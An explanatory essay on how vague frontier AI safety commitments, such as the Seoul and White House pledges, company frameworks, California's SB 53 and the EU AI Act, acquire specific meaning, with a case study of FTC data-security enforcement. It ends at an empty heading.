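# How vague AI safety commitments are later made specific

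## What a vague safety commitment is and who can give it meaning

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The promises cover "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's "severe risks" would count as "intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated". The full text, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not specify how many deaths or how much damage makes a risk severe, or what evidence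 would show that a safeguard is adequate.

The companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs, where it qualifies testing during training, the use of outside evaluations, consultation with governments and the private sharing of information with them.

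Some of the text is clear, however. The signatories had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and a company that published nothing by then broke its commitment under any interpretation. Signatories also had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable.

A vague safety commitment is open-textured, meaning that its key words do not determine in advance which cases they cover. Anyone who wants to know what it requires has to find out who has since specified their meaning, and with what authority.

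### Open texture

The idea of open texture in law comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who set it out in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear from the word "vehicle" whether it also covers bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates, which share only some features with the plain cases. Whoever applies the rule must judge whether the new thing is similar enough in the respects that matter, and that judgment is partly a choice. Canons of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

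Better drafting would not remove this vagueness. Hart traces it to two handicaps, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. People who write a rule cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the ones they missed. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a child brings one to the park, somebody has to weigh the two, and that decision settles both what the rule is for and what "vehicle" means in it.

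The term "severe risk" also has clear and unclear cases. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent clearly poses such a risk. It is harder to classify a model that saves a trained chemist some weeks of work, and the signatories at Seoul had not agreed how much help to an expert is too much.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, doubted that words settle even the plain cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) retells his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule against vehicles excluded it without asking what the rule was for. The same problem arises with "deploy", which looks like one of the clearer words in AI commitments. A company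 that runs a powerful model throughout its own offices but sells it to nobody has not deployed it in one common sense, though much of the danger may already be present. A reader who follows Fuller would look to the purpose of the promise and count internal use as deployment, while a reader who keeps to the word might not.

### When a detailed rule pays for itself

Even if open words always leave choices for later, drafters must decide how many to leave. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), treats this as a question of costs and timing. In this usage, a rule such as a speed limit of 50 has its content before anyone acts. A broad duty, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its content afterwards, when a court or regulator judges what someone did. (Kaplow calls the broad duty a "standard", a word that in AI policy usually means a technical document.)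 The difference does not depend on length, since a rule may be one number or a hundred pages.

Rules usually take more work to write than broad duties, because somebody has to do the research and make the choices up front. They usually take less work to apply, because a broad duty leaves each judge and each person who wants to comply to work out what it requires. Suppose a detailed rule takes 300 more hours of expert time to write than a broad duty and saves 8 hours of interpretation per case. The rule saves time overall from the 38th case on, when the savings reach 304 hours. In general, a rule saves time once the number of cases exceeds the extra drafting time divided by the time saved per case.

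These figures are invented, but they are useful for thinking about frontier AI, where there are few developers and the facts change quickly. If each of the sixteen original Seoul signatories makes one release decision a year that calls for interpretation, the rule breaks even during its third year, provided it still fits the technology by then. If the drafters have to rewrite it from scratch every year, they spend 300 units each year to save 128, and the broad duty is much better on this count.

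However, this count of cases may be too low. Kaplow's costs of interpretation fall on people deciding how to act as well as on courts, so a company's internal review of whether a model has reached a threshold is also a case. If sixteen companies each made four releases a year and checked each release against three thresholds, there would be 192 cases a year, and a rule that lasted only one year would save 1,536 units. The small number of developers is therefore a weaker argument for vague wording than it first appears. A better argument is that whoever writes a rule may not yet know what to put in it.

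A serious objection to leaving the content for later is that, with a frontier model, the event that finally settles what "adequately mitigated" meant could be the catastrophe the promise was meant to prevent. Broad duties work tolerably well for road accidents because there are many of them, most are small, and other drivers learn something from each judgment. Kaplow's analysis can account for this objection, since people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily look up than a duty whose content is settled after they act. In the same invented units, suppose a catastrophe does 100,000 units of harm and a clear rule lowers its probability by one in a thousand per case. The rule then saves another 100 units per case, for a total of 108, and covers its upfront cost by the third case.

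That result depends on the rule requiring the right thing. If the rule specifies the wrong test or an obsolete safeguard, the extra 100 units disappear, and developers may keep following it when something else would protect people better. Hart warned that rigid definitions settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The objection is therefore a strong argument against waiting for a court to rule on a disaster, but a much weaker argument for writing every detail today.

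Hart described an arrangement that avoids both. A legislature sets a very general duty, such as to provide "safe systems of work", and holds back sanctions until an expert body has studied the industry and specified what counts as safe. The duty is then made specific after the statute passes but before the conduct it governs, which is the timing that matters. Hart also explained that some subjects don't need this arrangement. The law can forbid killing by a fixed rule with a few exceptions, because very little outweighs protecting life. A few parts of AI safety seem ready for fixed rules on similar grounds, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a duty to publish test results before release. But it is too early to fix by rule how much protection is enough against a model that helps with biology.

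### Why drafters choose open words

The reason drafters give most openly for vague commitments is that the science is uncertain. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches "given the evolving state of the science", provided they announced and explained the changes. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science" in a statement carried by The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). A company has an interest in saying so, but people without that interest reached a similar conclusion. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation and that experts disagreed about the probability of severe harms. They advised policymakers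 to build in ways to adapt thresholds, including by changing what they measure. Such uncertainty is a fair reason to leave a risk threshold open, but a poor one for leaving open who decides whether a model has crossed it, since no experiment will answer that.

Vague wording also lets parties sign a commitment when they would not agree on a more exact one. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to release model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how they would make that decision. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others held theirs back, so a more precise commitment would have forced at least one company to change its practice or refuse to sign.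 Governments did much the same at Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks", but they left setting those thresholds for later.

Fear of liability is harder to document. A company that publishes a number gives regulators and plaintiffs something to check its conduct against, and its lawyers will know that. For the voluntary pledges, we can only infer this fear from the companies' incentives. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, provides firmer evidence that people bargain over legal exposure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement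 for independent audits starting in 2030, exempted false statements that developers made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

### Pledge, framework and law

The same vague term can appear in a public pledge, a company's own policy or a statute, but its force differs in each. A company that breaks a public pledge usually risks little more than its reputation. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) commits companies to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to learn how it can cause harm. As Ee and O'Brien observed, the companies did not promise to let the results decide whether they would release the model. They also did not specify who would audit them or hold them to account, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard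 agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

A small revision two months later changed which models the commitments covered. The July promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have released several models without any of them being covered. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so it would cover that company's next major advance. Both versions were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The wording leaves unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 meets that description.

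The Seoul signatories agreed to make their general commitments more specific in frontier safety frameworks, which each company writes for itself. A framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, and describes those safeguards. It can replace "severe" with a description of something a model can do, which an evaluator can then test. It can also leave other terms vague, for example by promising "appropriate" safeguards at a well-defined threshold. Unless a law limits this, the company interprets its own framework and may rewrite it at any time.

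SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of model weights. Legislators set some specific numbers themselves. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it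 threatens imminent death or serious injury. The legislators let the developer decide how low a risk must be and which safeguards are good enough; the bill, in the Assembly committee's words, "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer may also make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As a side effect, the statute gives developers a reason to draft loosely, because breaking a promise can now be illegal and a vague promise is almost impossible to break.

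The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on developers directly. Every provider of a general-purpose model must, with some exceptions for open-source releases, keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity. A company cannot weaken these duties by editing its own policy. But "adequate" and "state of the art" are about as vague as anything in the Seoul text. Under the Act, a code of practice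 gives them more specific meaning until European technical standards are ready. Providers that follow those standards will be presumed to comply.

### Five routes to a specific meaning

Companies give a vague commitment meaning when one developer writes a definite threshold or safeguard into its framework and its rivals copy it, improve on it or decline to match it. Standards bodies do so when they set detailed requirements or test methods and a law, a contract or a company's own policy adopts them. Regulators issue guidance that tells developers in advance what they will accept as compliance. In enforcement actions and lawsuits, agencies and courts apply a vague word to something a company has already done, although a ruling on a small breach can still prevent a large one. When an incident shows what the old wording allowed, the resulting pressure leads companies or legislators to rewrite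 the text itself.

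## Finding the open words and scoring how specific a text is

Before following any of these routes, a reader has to know which words in a commitment still need a meaning. Most commitments mix definite and open language, often within one sentence, so it helps to take a sentence at a time and ask seven questions of it:

1. Who must act?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. How does anyone measure the trigger?
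4. What must the company then do?
5. By when?
6. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the response was enough?
7. What follows from a breach?

A question about a commitment is settled if the company's lawyer and its harshest critic would give the same answer after reading the text. If they would differ, the reader should mark the word that allows it and look for a definition elsewhere, since a number may appear several pages later or in a statute. Sometimes the drafters have left the question to a board or a government, and the reader should record which one. Verbs matter as much as adjectives, because a company that says it "may" pause training has described an option, however exact the rest of the sentence is.

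### Two promises not to deploy

In AGORA's text, the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" clearly applies to each company that signed. When a company must stop is much less clear, because that depends on whether it "cannot" keep a model's risks below its thresholds. "Cannot" could mean that no safeguard could ever work, which a company can nearly always deny, or that the company has no working safeguard ready on the launch date. The signatories also attached no method for measuring the risk.

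The required action is unclear, even though "at all" makes it sound firm. A company usually learns what a model can do by testing it, and by then it has already developed at least part of the model. The promise could oblige it to stop training, to delete the weights or only to build nothing more capable. The promise also sets no deadline, which matters most if the company discovers the danger after release.

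Readers have disagreed even about who sets the thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* described them as "specific agreed-upon thresholds" that the companies would define with governments and others. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company would outline when risks would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable. Freshfields is closer to the text of the commitments, in which companies consult governments only "as appropriate". The signatories set no penalty for a breach and named nobody to hear complaints.

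OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a matching sentence. If a model's remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI released the document in May 2026 as its framework under California's SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice.

| Question | Seoul promise | OpenAI, 2026 |
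|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each signatory | OpenAI OpCo LLC in the US, OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU |
| What triggers the duty? | Safeguards "cannot" keep risks below the company's own thresholds | Remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| How does anyone measure it? | No method | Tests against risk tiers, then a "holistic judgment" |
| What must the company do? | Neither develop nor deploy the model | Not deploy it until further safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk |
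| By when? | No time given | Tests come before deployment; no deadline for withdrawing a released model |
| Who decides? | The company | The company, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
| What follows from a breach? | Nothing in the text | A remediation plan under the EU code; a possible civil penalty under SB 53 |

OpenAI's sentence is clearly more specific about who must act and what happens after a breach, mostly because two laws now back it. It is hardly more specific about how much risk is too much. OpenAI describes the kind of harm it means, using the same figures for deaths and damage as SB 53, but gives no probability at which the risk of such harm becomes unacceptable.

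The risk tiers help only partly. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition fixes the baseline year but leaves "meaningful" open. OpenAI also doesn't state which tier would be unacceptable with which safeguards. It sets pass marks for its tests in advance but doesn't include them in the framework, and it weighs the results together with other evidence.

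OpenAI's practice has clarified one part of that judgment. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so publicly in August 2026 with an upcoming model called Astra, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its Preparedness Framework, an older and separate policy. Resolving doubt this way makes the trigger considerably stricter than its wording suggests, at least for as long as OpenAI continues the practice.

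The newer sentence is narrower than the Seoul promise because it forbids only deployment, not development. A reader has to turn to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to learn that a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. That framework also lets the company's leadership reject the advisory group's advice. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework in May, it called the old one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the old framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anyone answering the seven questions for a company framework should therefore write down the document and its date next to each answer.

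### Which signatories have a framework at all

Some Seoul signatories have published nothing that a reader could apply the questions to. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twenty companies that had signed by December 2025. Twelve of them had published a safety framework, and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. At least six companies had therefore broken the pledge to publish a framework by the French summit.

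The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) also checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. The Seoul promise covers halting both deployment and development, but only nine frameworks give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The rarest element, in seven frameworks, is a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a company could stay below a threshold by testing badly.

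METR's comparison is a good index to the frameworks and includes the relevant passages for each element. It records whether a company addresses a subject, but a company can do that without committing to anything, so someone also has to grade how binding the wording is.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions for the White House commitments

The 2023 White House commitments came with no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

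Wang and colleagues had to supply meanings for vague words themselves. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. The researchers gave a company the point if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This criterion is easier to check than the original promise, but "adequate" is still vague.

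Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, answering yes or no to whether the company had kept its word. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, but they would have agreed on roughly half by chance if each said yes about as often as the final results do. The team settled the other cases by discussion and named ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements, along with uneven documentation.

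The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish anything before the cut-off. Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%. Companies that make no audio or image models received these points automatically, which raised this average. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

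Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The published paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%, it could not exceed 20.8%.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company leaves its models unprotected. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, and all of them have reason not to describe their defences to attackers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so the need for secrecy does not fully explain the lack of public evidence from the others.

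### Scoring the wording of twelve frameworks

A later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded companies' promises rather than evidence that they had kept them. It took the same twelve frameworks that METR had compared and scored each on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 75% on one it addresses in substantial detail. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two colleagues then reviewed everything.

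The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. However, the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company has done a third of what anyone could reasonably ask of it now.

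A more informative figure is what they call the peer ceiling, which combines the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. It was 54%, three times the median. A company could in principle reach it by copying clauses that other companies already publish, which makes it hard to argue that firmer wording is impossible.

Several of those clauses answer one of the seven questions well. Naver committed to evaluating its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up its own development is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, listed the offices that make up its governance board and promised an annual external audit. But no company gave a number for how well its safeguards must work,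 such as the largest share of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's restrictions) that may succeed.

The ceiling may still make the industry look better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. They point out that an ambitious promise is easier to publish when there is less pressure to carry it out. A company whose models are far from a dangerous threshold, for instance, gives up little by promising to stop there.

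The study also identifies two drafting habits that keep a company's options open. One is discretionary language, which is common in promises to pause. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". No one could show that xAI had broken this promise, because "may" lets it either shut the system down or keep it running. The other habit is reserving the right to judge risk against what competitors have released, as several companies do.

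The other habit is deferred specification, in which a company promises to develop a safeguard later instead of describing it now. Companies tend to do this with safeguards for their most capable models. Anthropic described its protections for its lower safety level in detail, but described those for the next level mostly by the results they should achieve. OpenAI gave details of its security for models of "High" capability but not for "Critical" ones, and G42 specified deployment safeguards for three of its four levels. This order is natural because companies have more experience with weaker models, but it leaves outsiders least able to check the safeguards for the models that would be most dangerous.

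### What a score leaves out

A company can have a specific framework and still ignore it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, even though it had committed to sharing such results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices would score badly if its lawyers kept the published text brief. Readers also can't tell from the documents whether a threshold is in the right place, so a company that sets one far too high still gets credit for having it.

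Scores also depend heavily on who writes the rubric. METR found a commitment on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks, but the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at 10% or less for evaluation frequency. Both can be right, because METR checked whether a framework covered the subject and SaferAI looked for a regular schedule. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% overall. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers conduct and research, had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

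Three of the six researchers behind the SaferAI scores had helped write the model of risk management from which the criteria come, so the scores partly measure how far companies agree with those three. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which ranked third. The researchers disclose this, and they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can check each of G42's marks.

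Any total score depends on a judgement about what matters, even if that judgement is unstated. In the White House study, every indicator counts equally, and there are seven for public reporting but three for the security of model weights. Reporting therefore makes up 23% of a company's score and security 10%, simply because the White House listed more items under reporting. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies also do to sell them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues observe that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

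A company can score well for detail without specifying which attackers its security has to stop. Amazon had the highest score for describing its security measures, 74%, after giving nearly three pages of specifics such as the encryption standards it uses. These are real commitments and easy to audit, but strong encryption is ordinary practice for a cloud company. G42 wrote that it should be "highly unlikely" for even a state-sponsored group to obtain the weights of a model that needs this protection. G42 was vaguer, but it specified which attackers the security has to stop. Stelling and colleagues score the goal and the measures under separate criteria, but the difference isn't visible in the total score.

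Finally, companies revise their policies faster than researchers update their studies. The SaferAI team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists five later versions, up to 3.4. The team also scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, which the company announced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and replaced with 3.1 the following April. The company scores are best treated as a record of 2025, but readers can still apply the criteria to the current policies.

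### When an open word is the right one

Drafters cite unsettled science as a reason for vague wording, and it is also a serious objection to scoring texts by how specific they are. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defended qualitative thresholds for their "important flexibility". A number can also be less exact than it looks. Suppose a company promised that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks would succeed. The result would depend on which jailbreaks the testers tried, and the company could meet the target by choosing easy ones. A promise that safeguards will withstand "realistic" attackers is harder to check, but it is also harder to meet with a weak test.

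Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. Loose and changing language may suit a framework that mainly helps a company learn how to manage new risks. It becomes a problem when regulators and the public also rely on the framework to hold the company to account, as they now do under SB 53 and the EU code. They think current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability.

These figures suggest that immature science can excuse only some of the low scores. For risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk to tolerate, the peer ceiling was only 39% and the median was 17%, so it is plausible that nobody yet knows how to do this well. For governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Banks and nuclear operators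 have long had such arrangements, and a company can appoint an auditor without a better science of AI evaluation.

Where a term has to stay open, drafters can at least mark it as unfinished. OpenAI did this when it called most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and set none for harmful manipulation. This is more useful than a confident-sounding adjective, and a date for the next attempt would make it more useful still. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, with details in an appendix if necessary. They also suggest different terms for companies in different businesses, as in the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Companies with no models of their own would then not have had to promise to protect model weights.

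## How "reasonable" data security got its content

American regulators have long told companies to keep personal data "reasonably" secure, and European law requires "appropriate" measures. For years, neither word came with a list of required steps. Much of their meaning is now settled, and because this happened through published complaints, court opinions and rules, readers can trace when each step happened and who took it.

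### From broken promises to a list of bad practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took up online privacy in 1995 at the urging of Congress. It had no general privacy statute to enforce, so it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency encouraged companies to write their own privacy policies and treated a broken promise as deception. In 1998 it announced a settlement in its first internet privacy case, against the web host GeoCities. However, this approach did not cover companies that made no privacy promises.

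Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) counted just over 170 privacy-related complaints since 1997, nearly all of which ended in settlements. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but lawyers read each one as a precedent. One former FTC official, by then in private practice, was surprised to find lawyers analysing "literally every word". The FTC wanted lawyers to read settlements this way. It published them together with the complaints behind them, and its staff cited old cases in internal memos proposing new ones. Because it could bring only a few cases a year, it picked ones that would warn a whole industry.

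These complaints gave "reasonable" its content, mostly by showing what was not reasonable. A typical complaint quoted the company's general promise and then listed what the company had failed to do. Solove and Hartzog combined the lists into a fairly detailed catalogue of inadequate practices, such as storing data in plain text, leaving known flaws unrepaired, letting people share passwords and throwing records into unsecured dumpsters. If anything, companies' own policies became vaguer over the same period, as lawyers avoided wording that could commit their clients to specific measures. The vaguer wording gave companies little protection, because the FTC interpreted it according to what competent firms were already doing.

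The FTC could give "reasonable" specific content only where competent firms agreed. It based its list of bad security practices largely on industry norms and on more detailed federal rules for health records and financial institutions, and security specialists mostly agreed with the list. There was no such agreement on how a company should obtain consent or what it may do with data afterwards, and the FTC produced no comparable standard for those questions.

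David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that companies in security cases rarely had a serious argument that they had met industry norms. Pursuing the worst offenders is sensible for a small agency, but companies learn from such cases what security is plainly inadequate and still have to guess how much is enough. Companies also settle to avoid publicity, even when they might have won, so for years hardly anyone tested the FTC's reading of the law in court.

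That mattered more from 2005, when the agency began to treat poor security as "unfair" even if the company had promised nothing. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An appeals court first considered whether this test gave companies fair warning about their security in 2015.

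### A vague law and a vague order

Hackers broke into the systems of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that it had no notice of which security measures the law required. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected this argument in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015) and let the case proceed. The judges reasoned that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. Under the statute, Wyndham had to compare the likely harm to customers at its current level of security with the cost of improving it.

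This leaves close cases uncertain, but the judges did not think Wyndham's was close. The FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at critical points in its network and of leaving some factory-set passwords unchanged, rather than of using weak firewalls and passwords.

The judges agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's settlement orders were of little use for working out what the statute required, since they set future duties for one company and contained no admission of wrongdoing. The complaints in those cases were more useful. A 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. But the judges also recognised that it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read such documents, and the FTC's lawyer could give no example of the agency telling the public to do so.

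Wyndham lost partly because it had argued seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved the court's deference, so it could hardly demand precise notice of the FTC's interpretation. It settled later that year, and no court ever decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better three years later. Its billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer, against company policy, which exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. A security firm downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, the firm arranged for the FTC to get the file. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to maintain it for at least twenty years. LabMD had gone out of business by the time of the appeal.

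The Eleventh Circuit struck down the order as too imprecise to enforce in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The judges imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of violating it by not adopting some measure, X. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme does not need X, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would disagree. The court could not use the order to decide between them, so the FTC could not prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the court ordered X anyway, the FTC could come back for Y and then Z, until the court was managing LabMD's business. A company that disobeyed such an order faced penalties of up to $41,484 per violation or per day, and the judges thought that imposing them under so imprecise an order might deny due process.

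In *Wyndham* the Third Circuit judged the breadth of a statute, while in *LabMD* the Eleventh Circuit judged the breadth of an order to one company, so the decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had broken the law, and so seems to have avoided a split with the Third, as the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy noted. Each decision binds only the courts of its own region. If both are right, a legislature may write "reasonable" into a statute, but an agency that wants to punish a company for disobeying an order must first specify the conduct. The Eleventh Circuit suggested an order it could have enforced, which would have required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

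### What later orders specified

Within about a year, the FTC was issuing different orders. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020) describes seven from 2019. Andrew Smith, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, attributed the change to a public hearing in December 2018 and the agency's defeat in *LabMD*. To address the failures in each complaint, the new orders required safeguards such as yearly training, access controls, systems for installing software fixes, and encryption.

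One of the seven companies was ClixSense, which paid people to take surveys and view advertisements. Hackers had published some of its users' data and offered more for sale. ClixSense agreed to a twenty-year order that requires measures such as encrypting personal information and monitoring for attempts to extract it. The law firm Sunstein's *Twenty Years Under the Microscope* describes the order as elaborate for a fairly small business in a field that is not especially sensitive.

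The FTC also changed how outsiders check compliance. Its orders had long required an independent assessment every two years. Under the new orders, Smith explained, assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own sampling, employee interviews and document review. They must keep their working papers, and the FTC can refuse to reapprove an assessor who does poor work. The law firm Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security* adds that companies may not mislead their assessors. A senior manager or officer must also certify compliance to the FTC every year.

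However, the FTC kept the wording that had failed in court. The revised orders combined a general duty to run a security programme with specific measures, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Summarizes 2019 Changes to Data Security Orders* explains. A company could therefore take every listed measure and still face a claim that its programme as a whole was unreasonable, which is the kind of claim that the judges in *LabMD* thought no court could enforce. *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020) criticised the changes, but the FTC has kept the combination. Its 2025 order against the web host GoDaddy requires both a comprehensive security programme and named measures such as multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs more than a password to log in.

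### Nineteen years to rewrite a rule

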